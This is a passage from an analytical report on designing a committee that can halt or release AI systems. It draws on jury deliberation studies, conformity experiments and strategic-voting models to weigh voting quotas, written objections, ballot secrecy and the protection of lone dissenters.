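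Hastie and colleagues distinguish "evidence-driven" from "verdict-driven" discussion. In an evidence-driven discussion, jurors try to agree on what happened before they choose a verdict. In a verdict-driven one, they declare their verdicts at the start and then argue for them. *Are Hung Juries A Problem?* (Hannaford-Agor, Hans and colleagues, 2002) reviews the research and reports that jurors in the minority get more opportunity to make their case when the verdict must be unanimous, and that juries that don't need unanimity often stop talking once they have enough votes.

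Discussion changed the result in 13 of the 69 juries. Four deadlocked, and nine, or about one in eight of all the juries, returned a different verdict from the one most jurors had favoured at the start. These figures combine all three voting rules, so they don't show that unanimity changed any verdicts. But they suggest that discussion matters often enough to be worth protecting on a body whose mistakes could do great harm.

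Mock juries are a poor guide to how often real juries deadlock, because their verdicts send nobody to prison and experimenters usually impose a time limit. Across the laboratory studies, juries of twelve that started out closely divided deadlocked between 29% and 71% of the time, far more often than real juries do.

### Real juries that could outvote a dissenter

Between 1998 and 2001, Arizona's Supreme Court allowed researchers to film the deliberations of civil juries. These juries had eight members and needed six votes to reach a verdict. Diamond and colleagues analysed 50 of them. Thirty-three were unanimous, sixteen reached a verdict with at least one juror dissenting, and one deadlocked.

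White's prediction was right about many of these juries. Most debated the evidence seriously, and some kept trying to persuade a dissenter whose vote they did not need. On one jury, seven members had agreed on an amount of damages and the eighth wanted more. The seven continued arguing until she accepted their figure, and then they applauded.

Other juries behaved as the dissenting justices had feared. On 37 of the 50, somebody mentioned before the verdict that six votes would be enough, and on twelve this happened in the first ten minutes. It happened that early on six of the sixteen juries that ended up divided, but on only six of the 33 that agreed. One foreperson asked the bailiff whether the lone dissenter could be excused, learned that he had to stay, and told the dissenter, "no offense, but we are going to ignore you". On another jury, members began signing the verdict form while the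 dissenter was still explaining her view. Two of them then expressed some sympathy for it, but the jurors kept signing.

A third jury is probably the most useful example for a body that can halt AI systems. Its members disagreed about what a legal instruction meant, and the outvoted juror had read it correctly. The others ended the discussion when they found they had enough votes. If they had needed one more vote, they might have asked the judge what the instruction meant.

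The outvoted jurors were reasonable. They spoke about as much as the other jurors, and none of them defended a position by misremembering evidence or misunderstanding the law. The judges had recorded how they would have decided, and they agreed with the majority in eight of the divided cases and with the dissenters in six. Judges can be wrong too, but the dissenters' views in those six cases deserved an answer.

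Jurors also rated their deliberations on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Average rating | Outvoted jurors | Jurors in the majority | Jurors on unanimous juries |
|---|---|---|---|
| How open-minded the other jurors were | 4.4 | 5.1 | 6.0 |
| How thoroughly the jury considered others' views | 4.9 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| How influential the juror was | 3.4 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The second column is more informative than the first, because people who lose a vote can be expected to complain. Even the winners thought that a divided jury had considered people's views less thoroughly. But every jury in the sample worked under the same rule. The unanimous ones just happened to agree, and agreeing may have given their members fonder memories of the discussion. Hastie and colleagues assigned the rules at random and found the same pattern, which makes the finding more convincing.

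### How often juries deadlock, and why

Juries that must be unanimous usually reach a verdict. State courts average a 6.2% deadlock rate, but the rate varies widely. Between 1996 and 1998, it ranged from 0.1% in Pierce County, Washington, to 14.8% in Los Angeles among the 30 large urban courts that Hannaford-Agor and colleagues studied for the National Center for State Courts. The voting rule explains little of that range, because only Louisiana and Oregon accepted split verdicts in serious criminal trials at the time. Differences in record-keeping explain some of it, because some courts counted a jury as deadlocked if it failed to agree on at least one charge, and others only if it failed to agree on every charge. In federal criminal trials, which require unanimity, the rate stayed between 2.1% and 3.0% from 1980 to 1997.

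Juries usually deadlock because of more than one holdout. The researchers also surveyed jurors, lawyers and judges in nearly 400 trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC, and knew the final vote of 43 deadlocked juries. Eighteen of these had only one or two jurors in the minority. About half of the eighteen had just one, so a single holdout was responsible for roughly one deadlock in five.

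Most of the deadlocked juries had been divided from the beginning. Only 17% of them started with a large majority for either side, compared with 57% of the juries that reached a verdict. The researchers judged the main cause to be weak evidence in 27 of 43 cases, doubts about police testimony in seven, concerns about the fairness of the law in seven and complexity in two. Personal conflict contributed to thirteen deadlocks but was never the main cause. This part of the study was exploratory, and the researchers did not have several people classify the cases independently, but the findings fit the rest of the evidence. If a stop body cannot agree, it should probably look for weaknesses in the evidence before blaming its members.

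Allowing split verdicts reduces deadlock by about as much as the share of deadlocked juries with only one or two holdouts would predict. Kalven and Zeisel found that juries deadlocked in 5.6% of trials where the law required unanimity and in 3.1% where it did not. In their data, 42% of deadlocked juries had only one or two holdouts. If a ten-of-twelve rule had resolved those cases and changed nothing else, the rate would have fallen to 3.2%, close to the 3.1% they observed. States differ in other ways, so the close match may be partly luck. Oregon reportedly had an even lower rate, 0.4% of felony trials, but the journalist Roger Parloff doubted that figure because half of the counties in the survey had reported no deadlocks in three years.

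Unanimity has a much larger effect on how many dissenters remain at the end. Federal civil juries, which must be unanimous, deadlocked only 0.8% of the time between 1980 and 1997, and Delaware's deadlocked 2.7% of the time in the late 1990s. Where the law allows civil juries to return split verdicts, they often do. In Arizona, 32% of the juries did so, as did 34% in Ohio and 57% in Kentucky. The cases are not identical, but the gap is so wide that most would-be dissenters must end up joining the majority when the rule requires unanimity.

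Some jurors probably join a unanimous verdict without changing their minds. Hannaford-Agor and colleagues asked jurors what they would have decided alone. In 54% of trials, at least one juror preferred a different outcome from the jury's final vote on the most serious charge. The true figure may be lower, since one juror in eight skipped the question and others may have misunderstood it. Even so, an auditor should not treat a unanimous vote as proof that every member agrees with the decision.

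### Opposite vetoes on a stop body

A criminal jury must be unanimous either to convict or to acquit, so a holdout can prevent a verdict but cannot impose one, and both sides have to persuade. A stop body has no equivalent of a hung jury, because the system either goes ahead or does not. If a halt requires unanimity, one member who wants a launch can secure it by refusing to vote for a halt, without giving a reason. Members who want a halt have the same advantage if release requires unanimity. Each rule forces only one side to argue its case, so the jury findings probably overstate how much either rule would improve discussion on a stop body.

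The next table compares the two rules for the example committee of five, including the opposite powers they give a holdout. Its last row shows, for a cost ratio of 100, how accurate members would have to become through discussion for unanimity to do as well as a quota of two does with no gain in accuracy.

| | Unanimity to halt | Unanimity to release |
|---|---|---|
| Who must persuade every colleague | Members who want a halt | Members who want to proceed |
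| What a lone holdout can do | Let the system go ahead | Halt the system |
| How often one mistaken member overrides four correct ones | 41% of dangerous systems | 33% of safe systems |
| Accuracy needed to match a quota of two | Detection rate of 99.6% | False alarm rate of 2.4% |

Discussion is unlikely to raise a detection rate from 80% to 99.6%. It could more plausibly cut false alarms from 10% to 2.4%, particularly if most of them come from misreadings that a colleague can correct. These figures assume independent votes, and discussion tends to make votes more alike, which narrows the differences between the results of different quotas. On these numbers, though, better discussion alone cannot justify requiring unanimity to halt a system, and it would have to be remarkably effective to justify requiring unanimity to release one. Strategic voting gives further reasons to be wary of both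 rules.

Discussion adds something only when members learn from it, so it also doesn't help if holdouts simply give in. If a lone holdout always gives in, unanimity to halt produces the same results as a quota of four, and unanimity to release produces the same results as a quota of two. A designer who expects this could write the equivalent quota into the charter and spare members the pressure.

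The side to which the charter gives the benefit of the doubt may also persuade colleagues more easily. *A Jury of One* notes that in mock juries, a minority arguing for acquittal wins colleagues over more easily than one arguing for conviction, probably because jurors must acquit if they have a reasonable doubt, so the minority only has to create one. Similarly, a charter that requires a halt unless the evidence shows that a system is safe enough should help members who favour a halt, while one that allows a halt only on proof of danger should help those who favour the launch. The charter's standard of proof could therefore affect the discussion as much as its quota does.

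### Discussion without a veto

The experiments show that discussion improves when a jury has to be unanimous, but they don't show that a veto is the only way to improve it. In simulations by Grim and colleagues, unanimous juries were more accurate than juries that decided by simple majority or by 80%, whatever the mix of jurors. The simulated jurors share one piece of evidence at a time, and the program records a verdict when more than half of them agree, another when 80% do and a third when all do. Unanimity comes last, after the jurors have heard the most evidence, and no juror ever uses a veto. A majority vote at that point would give the same answer, so the whole advantage of unanimity in the model comes from longer discussion. Real members share evidence less reliably than simulated ones, so a stop body cannot count on the same gain just by meeting for longer.

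A minimum deliberation time is one way to keep people talking. Diamond and colleagues note that three American states accept a split civil verdict only after six hours. The American Bar Association's 2005 principles would allow one after a reasonable period if five-sixths of the jurors, and at least six of them, agree. A stop body could refuse to count a vote to release until, say, two days after members receive the full file.

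A minimum deliberation time alone is unlikely to ensure thorough discussion, because a majority that has made up its mind can wait until the time is up. The Arizona juries deliberated for about five minutes per hour of trial whether or not they ended up unanimous, yet members of the divided juries thought their discussions less thorough. In the four-court study, deadlocked juries deliberated for about twice as long as the others but rated themselves less thorough.

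Requiring a written answer to every objection addresses the problem more directly. An objector would have to identify the evidence behind the objection, and members on the other side would have to answer it before the vote counted. They could point to a test result, concede the point or order a new test. The objector could record that the answer was inadequate but could not stop the vote, since the veto would return if the answer had to satisfy the objector. Under this rule, the Arizona jury that misread its instructions would probably have taken the question to the judge.

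The duty to explain a disagreement should apply to both sides. With a quota of two out of five, two members can halt a system against the wishes of the other three, so the smaller group may have no need to listen to the larger one. If the three believe that a faulty set-up caused an alarming test result, the two should have to explain why they disagree. Otherwise the low quota, which helps prevent missed halts, will also allow careless ones.

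Members could abuse this procedure by answering a serious objection with a sentence of boilerplate, or by filing a hundred trivial objections to delay a vote. To limit this, the chair could merge duplicates and set a deadline for new objections, and an outside auditor could read the exchange afterwards. Nobody seems to have tested written answers on a stop body or a jury, so the case for them rests on how juries go wrong without them.

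The timing of the first vote is easier to control. Hastie and colleagues found that verdict-driven juries deadlocked more often, and jurors on the deadlocked juries in the four-court study also remembered voting earlier than other jurors did. The early vote may be a symptom of disagreement, because jurors who sense a split may want to know how deep it goes. But postponing a show of hands takes almost no effort. Members can still write down their probabilities before the discussion, since a private estimate doesn't commit them to a side as a public vote does, but the chair should keep the figures private until the group has gone through the evidence.

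Some members may need prompting to speak. Gordon, in *All Together Now*, reports that up to a third of jurors don't actively participate in deliberations, and recommends training jurors to share information and raise minority views. Experts on a committee of five are less likely to stay silent than strangers on a jury, but a chair can still ask each member for the strongest evidence against their own position.

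If members remain divided, a stop body can ask for more evidence, which juries can rarely do. Since 1995, Arizona's courts have let a deadlocked jury tell the judge which issues divide it, so that the lawyers can address them. Judges there have reported good results, though only anecdotally. In the four-court study, judges in Los Angeles reopened four cases for further argument, and all four juries still deadlocked on at least one charge. New arguments about the same evidence may not help much. A stop body can commission a new test on the point in dispute, which should be more useful if weak evidence is the usual cause of disagreement.

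None of these requirements should delay an urgent halt. If a running system may be causing harm, enough members to meet the quota should be able to stop it first and answer objections afterwards. The waiting period and written answers should apply before a release and before the body decides to keep an emergency halt in place.

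## How groups treat a lone objector

A rule that every objection needs a written answer helps only if members raise their objections and stand by them. A member who thinks a system is dangerous may keep quiet if all their colleagues disagree. Psychologists have studied lone dissenters since the 1950s, mostly with students and trivial tasks, and their results bear on who should sit on a stop body and how it should vote.

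### One against a unanimous group

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) reports the best-known experiments. Seven to nine male students sat in a classroom and took turns saying which of three lines was as long as a fourth. People who did this without group pressure made mistakes less than 1% of the time. But all but one of the students were working for Asch, and they gave the same wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds. The real participant sat near the end of the row and heard most of their answers before giving his own.

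The 123 participants went along with the wrong answer 36.8% of the time. About a quarter of them never did, and a few nearly always did. In interviews afterwards, some of those who yielded said they had quickly concluded "I am wrong, they are right". Others had not wanted to spoil the results, or took their disagreement as a sign of a defect they had to hide. All who yielded underestimated how often they had done so, so a chair cannot measure the pressure in a meeting by asking members whether they felt any.

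Some participants who held out also came to believe that the group was right, but thought they had a duty to report what they saw. Members of a stop body need that attitude, because its quota is set on the assumption that each member votes on their own reading of the evidence.

Asch also varied the number of people who opposed the participant:

| Opponents | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
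| Wrong answers | 3.6% | 13.6% | 31.8% | 35.1% | 35.2% | 37.1% | 35.1% | 31.2% |

A lone objector on a committee of five faces four opponents, which on these figures is as hard as facing nine. Bond (2005), in *Group Size and Conformity*, found that Asch's publications give different sizes for some of the groups, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain. But Bond's own analysis of 125 similar experiments also found that majorities of three to seven had similar effects on people who answered aloud and face to face. Choosing five members rather than nine therefore does little to protect a lone objector.

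### Whether experts would do the same

The basic result has held up well. *Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) combined 133 experiments from 17 countries and found that participants followed the majority's error 29% of the time on average, or 25% in the closest replications of Asch. Conformity in the American studies had declined since the 1950s. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) tested 210 people at the University of Bern, each in a room with five actors, and found an error rate of 33%.

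Franzen and Mader offered about half of their participants one Swiss franc for each correct answer, which cut the error rate to 25%. It is unclear whether a larger reward would cut it further. Franzen and Mader describe a 1996 experiment by Robert Baron and colleagues in which a $20 prize roughly halved conformity on an easy eyewitness task but increased it on a difficult one. The sample was small, but the result is plausible because people who badly want to be right but are unsure of their own judgment have good reason to copy others. Judging a frontier model is both difficult and important, so members who take the job seriously may still conform.

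Franzen and Mader also asked political questions, which are more like a stop body's questions in that they have no visibly correct answer. When the actors all said that Swiss trade unions should have more power, 72% of participants agreed, compared with 29% when the actors all said no. The average gap over five questions was 38 percentage points. Neither intelligence nor self-esteem clearly predicted who would conform when judging lines, so appointing clever and confident people is unlikely to prevent conformity.

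These participants were students among strangers, with no professional reputation to protect. Bond and Smith found no difference in conformity between students and non-students, but only 15 of their 133 experiments used non-students. They also found that Americans conformed less to a majority from outside their own group, which modestly supports choosing members who do not think of themselves as part of the company.

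Following colleagues is sometimes reasonable. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, Deutsch and Gerard distinguish normative influence, where people try to meet others' expectations, from informational influence, where they treat what others say as evidence. In the five-member example, a system has only about a 0.1% chance of being dangerous when one member votes to halt and four do not, so a lone objector has good grounds for doubt. Those grounds are weaker if the other four all relied on the same company report. A member who lowers their estimate because of the others' votes has not defected, but one who changes a vote to avoid awkwardness has. Even the member finds it hard to tell which of these happened.

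Colleagues can also mislead each other by staying calm. Gordon describes an experiment in which smoke drifted into a room while students filled in questionnaires. Three-quarters of those who were alone reported it within six minutes. Of 24 students in groups of three, only three did, so at least five of the eight groups let the room fill with smoke. Those who kept quiet had decided the smoke was steam, smog or vapour from the air conditioning. Members of a stop body who see a strange test result could similarly take each other's silence to mean that it is harmless.

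### What an ally changes

When Asch gave the participant one ally who answered correctly, errors fell to a quarter of their previous level. Errors also fell when one actor broke from the majority but chose another wrong line. They fell by about a third if that line was less wrong than the majority's, and to 9% if it was more wrong. Breaking the majority's unanimity is therefore valuable in itself. On a stop body, one member's poor objection may make it easier for another to voice a good one, so a chair should not rush to dismiss poor objections.

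The protection ends if the ally changes sides. In one version, an actor supported the participant for six rounds, and 18 of 27 participants made no errors in that time. When the actor then joined the majority, errors rose to about the level of people who had been alone from the start. Errors rose less when the actor instead left the room. A defection on a stop body could therefore both remove a vote to halt and leave the other objector alone.

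As an illustration, if members of a five-person committee gave in at the rates Asch found, a lone objector would give in 35% of the time and an objector with an ally about 9%.

| | One objector | Two objectors |
|---|---|---|
| Halt survives with a quota of one | 65% | 94% |
| Halt survives with a quota of two | Never | 83% |

The 94% figure accounts for one objector being left alone if the other gives in. Members of real bodies can give reasons, which Asch's participants could not, and they discuss harder questions, so the true rates could be higher or lower. The comparison between one objector and two is more likely to apply to these bodies than the exact rates are.

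This is the main reason to reserve at least two seats for independent safety experts. But if the two make the same mistakes, they will tend to miss the same dangers, and then neither will have an objection for the other to support. The charter should direct appointers to look for people who are equally willing to call a halt but get their evidence from different places.

### First ballots in real juries

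Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel's *The American Jury* (1966) has the best-known data on what happens to dissenting minorities outside the laboratory. They used interviews with jurors to reconstruct the first ballots of 225 twelve-person criminal juries, then compared each ballot with the final result.

| Votes to convict on the first ballot | Juries | Acquitted | Deadlocked | Convicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
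| 0 | 26 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 to 5 | 41 | 91% | 7% | 2% |
| 6 | 10 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 7 to 11 | 105 | 5% | 9% | 86% |
| 12 | 43 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In 146 of these juries, the first ballot was split, with a majority on one side. The majority's verdict prevailed in about 87% of them, the minority's prevailed in about 4%, and roughly 9% deadlocked. The dissenting justices in *Johnson* said the minority succeeded in one trial in ten, a figure that may include deadlocks.

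Kalven and Zeisel concluded that a jury was likely to deadlock only if four or five of its twelve members were in the minority on the first ballot.

These figures show that discussion seldom reverses a first vote, so whatever distorts that vote will probably distort the decision. They do not show that pressure decided the verdicts, because strong evidence would produce both a large majority at the start and a matching verdict at the end, even without pressure. The figures also rely on jurors recalling their votes after the trial.

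On a stop body with a quota of two, two members who favour a halt on the first ballot have an easier task than a minority on a jury, because they only have to keep each other's support.

### How a minority persuades

If only one or two members see a danger and a halt needs more votes than that, they have to win colleagues over. Serge Moscovici and colleagues tested in 1969 whether a small minority can do this. They showed blue slides to groups of six, in which two people working for the experimenters called the slides green (described in Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues, *Minority Influence*, 2016). When those two always said green, the other four said green 8.4% of the time. When the two said green on only two-thirds of the slides, the other four did so 1.25% of the time, compared with 0.25% in groups where nobody was working for the experimenters.

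Moscovici and Elisabeth Lage compared minorities with majorities in 1976. When a consistent minority of two called blue slides green, the other participants did so in 10% of their answers. With a consistent majority of four, the figure was 40%. Participants then judged a range of blue-green shades on their own, and only those who had faced the consistent minority had shifted the point at which they began to call a shade green. The minority seemed to have changed how people judged colour, rather than just what they said in the group.

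The slides were blue, so a consistent minority can be persuasive even when it is wrong. Consistency also involves more than repeating one answer. Butera and colleagues describe a 1974 experiment in which two actors varied their answers with the brightness of the slide, and persuaded more people than actors who said "green" every time. In other studies, minorities that softened their tone won more open agreement than rigid ones. An objector on a body that can halt AI systems should probably keep to the same conclusion, tie it to particular test results and concede minor points.

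Minorities often influence people without changing their votes. *Minority Influence* (Wood et al., 1994), which combined 97 experiments, found that minorities had the most effect on private opinions about matters only indirectly related to their argument. They had less effect on private opinions about the matter itself and on what people said in public. *Self definition defensive processing and influence* (Wood, Pool and colleagues, 1996) reported that people seemed motivated to align themselves with majorities and keep their distance from minorities.

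A member who argues against releasing a model may therefore persuade colleagues that the company's tests are too weak in general but still lose the vote on that model. A chair can check for this by privately asking members again, after the discussion, how likely they think danger is. If several have raised their estimates but still intend to vote for release, the chair should ask them to explain why in writing. A later vote gives members more time to apply their general doubts to the model under review.

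### What only one member knows

An objector may also lose because the group never hears the fact behind the objection. Garold Stasser and William Titus showed this in 1985 by asking groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president. When every member had read all the information about the candidates, 83% of groups chose the best one. When Stasser and Titus divided that candidate's strengths among the members but gave everyone the weaknesses, only about one group in five did, although the members together still had all the information. Psychologists call such a problem a hidden profile.

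The members of a stop body could easily hold evidence that favors halting only when they combine it. Suppose all five members have read the same four reassuring results in the company's report, and each has found a different warning sign. Each member sees four reasons to release the model and one to halt it, but together they know of four reasons to release it and five to halt it. Having members gather evidence separately to reduce shared error creates this situation, so the benefit depends on getting them to share what they find.

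Simple probability explains part of the problem. If each person who knows a fact has a chance *m* of mentioning it, and *r* people know it, the chance that the group hears it is:

1 − (1 − m)^r

If each of five members has a 30% chance (*m*) of mentioning a fact they know, a fact known to all five comes up 83% of the time, a fact known to two comes up 51% of the time, and a fact known to only one comes up 30% of the time. Once a fact has been mentioned, people also tend to repeat it more if it was shared than if only one member knew it, and they tend to give more weight to facts that fit the choice they already prefer.

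In 2012, Li Lu and colleagues combined 65 studies of hidden profiles and found that groups facing one were about eight times less likely to reach the best answer than groups whose members all had the full information. In most of these experiments, researchers hid the decisive facts on purpose, so the results probably exaggerate how often this ruins a real decision. Still, James Larson and colleagues found in 1998 that teams of physicians also discussed shared information more than information only one of them had.

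In a 2006 experiment by Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, groups worked on hidden profiles, problems in which members can identify the best option only by pooling what each of them knows. Groups solved these more often when members initially preferred different options, even if none of them preferred the right one. Members who agree from the start have little reason to look for information they have missed.

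### Running the first vote

When members write down their probability before the discussion, they should also write down how they would vote and any fact their colleagues may not know. The evidence for writing first is strong by the standards of this field. Deutsch and Gerard ran a version of Asch's experiment with 24 chances to conform. Participants who answered aloud without writing anything first made 7.1 conforming errors on average. Those who wrote down their own answer before hearing the others averaged between 1.7 and 2.5, depending on whether they had to sign the sheet and hand it in. Writing on a pad wiped clean after each round helped less, so the chair should collect the sheets and keep them.

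Writing an answer down makes people stick to it, right or wrong, even when a colleague has a good argument for changing it. Members should therefore be free to change their estimate if they add a sentence explaining why. That sentence also helps an auditor tell whether a member responded to new evidence or switched sides without any.

Deutsch and Gerard also found that conforming errors rose from 5.9 to 12.5 when they promised theatre tickets to the most accurate groups, even though going along with a mistake could only hurt the group's score. About half of the participants in those groups mentioned feeling obligated to the others. Encouraging members of a stop body to see themselves as a close team could have the same effect.

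The meeting should begin with each member reporting the facts from the part of the file they were responsible for, and the chair reading out any fact that appears on only one sheet. In a 1995 experiment by Stasser and colleagues, groups whose members all knew who was the expert on what discussed more of the facts that only one member had.

The chair should give an opinion last. In a 1977 experiment by Matie Flowers, some group leaders announced their preferred solution at the start, while others held back and encouraged every point of view. Groups with the second kind of leader proposed more solutions and brought up more of the available facts. Because those leaders did two things differently, the experiment does not show how much the order of speaking contributed. Luppi and Parisi's model, in which jurors follow earlier speakers, is another reason for the chair to wait. The committee's recognised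 authority on a topic should present the technical facts early but also wait to give a verdict.

The first ballot could be secret, but the evidence for secrecy itself is weak. Bond and Smith found no significant difference in conformity whether or not the majority would learn a participant's answer, and Bond's later analysis agreed. However, few of the experiments used private answers, and in all of them participants learned the majority's view before answering. In a secret ballot, nobody knows how the others are voting, so its main advantage is probably that everyone votes at the same time. A simultaneous show of hands would also do this, but it would immediately identify the lone objector.

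If this ballot is only a trial vote, the chair could announce that at least one member voted to halt, without saying how many did. A lone objector would then not know they were alone, and the others would have to take the objection seriously without knowing whose it was. No one seems to have tested this on a body empowered to halt AI systems. The final vote has to reveal the count so that members can check it against the quota.

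A member who loses the final vote should be able to record a dissent, with the evidence for it and a prediction of what would show that it was right. This commits the member to a position and gives the next objector some of the support an ally would. But recording everything can discourage disagreement. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found in 2008 that members of the Federal Reserve's rate committee voiced less disagreement in meetings after the Fed decided to publish its transcripts. A stop body should therefore record votes and written dissents but not the discussion. Whether outsiders should see the dissents depends partly on how they could threaten or reward members.

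### Real dissent and devil's advocates

When nobody objects, a chair may ask someone to play devil's advocate, which is better than having no objector. In a 1986 experiment by David Schweiger and colleagues, groups that used a devil's advocate on a business case made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus, although the consensus groups enjoyed the work more.

Real dissent counters a group's bias better than an assigned devil's advocate does. In a 2002 study, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues put 201 managers and other employees into groups of three and let them choose further articles to read about a decision. Groups whose members agreed chose mostly articles that supported their view. A devil's advocate reduced this bias, but a member who really disagreed reduced it more. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that real dissenters also prompted more original ideas than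 devil's advocates did, and that an assigned advocate could lead people to think up more arguments for what they already believed.

The difference probably arises because everyone knows the advocate will stop objecting when the exercise ends. Colleagues can feel they have considered the other side without having to change anything. For the same reason, an advocate gives little protection to someone with a real objection, who needs an ally who will still support them when the group votes.

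A stop body should therefore appoint people who are likely to disagree, and use a devil's advocate only when the secret ballot is unanimous for release. The advocate should have a specific task, such as finding the test result that fits worst with the company's account and asking the outside testers about it. If their answer is worrying, the advocate may vote to halt.

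## How members vote when only a deciding vote matters

A member who sees danger may approve a release even without pressure from colleagues, because if she considers only the situations in which her vote would change the result, she may conclude that their judgment is better than hers. Economists call voting on this basis strategic voting. The quota calculations assumed honest voting, in which members follow their own reading of the evidence. Under a badly chosen quota, even careful members who all want the right answer have reason to vote strategically.

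### Reasoning from the deciding vote

The example committee has five members, with *d* = 0.8, *f* = 0.1, a 5% starting chance of danger and a cost ratio of 100. Under majority rule, it needs three votes to halt. One member reads the file and sees no danger. Her vote changes the result only if exactly two of the other four vote to halt, so she can ignore every other case and pick the vote that would be right in that one.

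But if her colleagues vote honestly and exactly two vote to halt, then two of them saw danger. Her own reading is safe, so two of the five readings indicate danger, which puts the chance of danger at 3.6%. That is above the threshold for halting at this cost ratio, about 1%, so she should vote to halt even though the system looks safe to her.

Austen-Smith and Banks (1996) made this point about juries in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*. Earlier proofs of Condorcet's theorem had mostly assumed honest voting. Austen-Smith and Banks showed that even when everyone shares a goal, honest voting by everyone is generally not a Nash equilibrium, because at least one member could do better by changing only their own vote. The exception is a committee that uses the best quota for its error rates and cost ratio.

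### How unanimity can convict the innocent

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, used this argument to show that requiring a unanimous vote to convict can lead juries to convict many innocent defendants and acquit many guilty ones. The chance of convicting an innocent defendant can also rise as the jury grows.

Suppose half of all defendants are guilty, each of twelve jurors reads the evidence correctly 80% of the time, and all of them want to convict only if the chance of guilt is at least 90%. If conviction had to be unanimous and they voted honestly, they would convict about one innocent defendant in 244 million. But a juror's vote changes the verdict only when the other eleven vote to convict. If those eleven are honest, they all saw signs of guilt, so a twelfth juror who saw signs of innocence should still put the odds of guilt at about a million to one and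 vote to convict.

If all jurors reasoned that way, they would convict everyone, and eleven votes to convict would be no evidence of guilt. In the stable pattern, jurors who see evidence of guilt always vote to convict, and jurors who see evidence of innocence do so 58% of the time. Eleven votes to convict then multiply the odds of guilt by 36, and a juror's own evidence of innocence divides them by four. That leaves odds of nine to one, or 90%, which is exactly the point where she has no reason to prefer either vote.

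The next table gives the error rates from this model. "Majority" means that more than half of the jurors must vote to convict. Under that rule, honest voting is rational at every jury size in the table.

| Jurors | Innocent convicted, unanimity | Innocent convicted, majority | Guilty acquitted, unanimity | Guilty acquitted, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 61% | 9.9% |
| 12 | 0.7% | 0.4% | 65% | 1.9% |
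| 24 | 0.8% | 0.02% | 68% | 0.1% |
| Upper or lower limit | 0.8% | 0% | 70% | 0% |

Unanimity protects the innocent better than a majority does in a jury of six, but in a jury of twelve it convicts the innocent and acquits the guilty more often. Adding jurors doesn't help, because a juror who saw evidence of innocence is indifferent between convicting and acquitting only if the other jurors' votes multiply the odds of guilt by 36, whatever the jury's size. In a bigger jury, more of the jurors who saw evidence of innocence vote to convict anyway (77% of them in a jury of 24), so each vote to convict is weaker evidence of guilt.

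Having jurors vote one after another doesn't solve the problem either. Dekel and Piccione showed in 2000 that the same predictions still hold, as *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* notes.

### What a single veto is worth

Unanimity to release reverses the direction of the error. Suppose a member of the example committee sees danger, and one objection is enough to halt the system. Her vote decides only if the other four all approve. If they are honest, none of them saw danger. The odds of danger are then:

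(0.05/0.95) · (0.8/0.1) · (0.2/0.9)^4 ≈ 0.001

If releasing a dangerous system is 100 times as bad as halting a safe one, a halt is worthwhile only if the odds of danger are at least 0.01. Her odds are lower than that, so she should approve the release despite what she saw. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.001. Her odds are just above that, so she slightly prefers a halt.

Again, the members can't all reason like this. If nobody ever objected, the silence of the other four would mean nothing, and a member who saw danger should rely on her own reading, which puts the chance at 30%. Let *q* be the probability that a member who sees danger objects. In the stable pattern, she is indifferent between objecting and approving:

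(π/(1 − π)) · (d/f) · ((1 − dq)/(1 − fq))^4 = 1/R

For a cost ratio (R) of 100, *q* is 0.80, so members who see danger withhold one objection in five. The same method works for every quota. The table shows the results at that ratio when all five members vote strategically and behave alike. Losses are in the same units as in the earlier tables.

| Quota | How members depart from honest voting | Missed halts | Needless halts | Expected loss | Loss if honest |
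|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% of those who see danger vote to proceed | 0.6% | 34% | 35 | 39 |
| 2 | They don't | 0.7% | 8% | 11 | 11 |
| 3 | 11% of those who see no danger vote to halt | 4.3% | 5.6% | 27 | 30 |
| 4 | 53% of those who see no danger vote to halt | 7.2% | 30% | 65 | 131 |
| 5 | Everyone always votes to halt | 0% | 100% | 95 | 336 |

A single-member veto therefore protects less when members vote strategically than when they vote honestly. Under a quota of one, honest members would miss 0.03% of dangerous systems, and strategic members miss about twenty times as many. A quota of two has roughly the same miss rate as strategic members under a quota of one, with a quarter of the needless halts.

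Strategic voting reduces the expected loss under every quota but two, where there is nothing to gain. Members who share a goal override their own readings only when they expect that to improve the result. But they can only partly make up for a bad quota, because they have to guess what the others saw.

The bigger danger is that the people who write the charter and the people who vote under it disagree about how much worse a missed halt is than a needless one. A legislature that considers a missed halt 1,000 times worse might require unanimity to release a system, so that almost no dangerous ones get through. If it then appoints five members who privately consider a missed halt only 10 times worse, those who see danger will object only 41% of the time, and the body will miss 13% of dangerous systems. If halting required unanimity, the same members would do even worse, missing 43% of dangerous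 systems and needlessly halting 3.9% of safe ones. Under a simple majority, they would miss 5.8% of dangerous systems and needlessly halt 0.9% of safe ones.

Members also don't have to follow the same strategy. At a ratio of 100 and a quota of one, another stable pattern has three members who object whenever they see danger and two who always approve. Its expected loss is 30, slightly better than the version in the table. It is easy to imagine this on a real committee, where two members might come to leave objections to the three who are known for raising them, so that an auditor who saw five approvals would be seeing the judgment of only three members.

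### When a lone objection is still right

A member who sees danger has a case for approving anyway only if the silence of the other four is good evidence of safety, and that evidence is weaker when members tend to make the same mistakes. If members' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the chance of danger when the other four saw nothing is 1.8%, compared with 0.1% if errors are independent. The member should then object if missing a danger is 100 times as bad as halting needlessly. At a correlation of 0.1, the chance is about 0.5%, and approving is still the better choice. The range that seemed reasonable for a stop body runs from 0.1 to 0.3, so it is unclear whether the argument would apply to a real one at this ratio.

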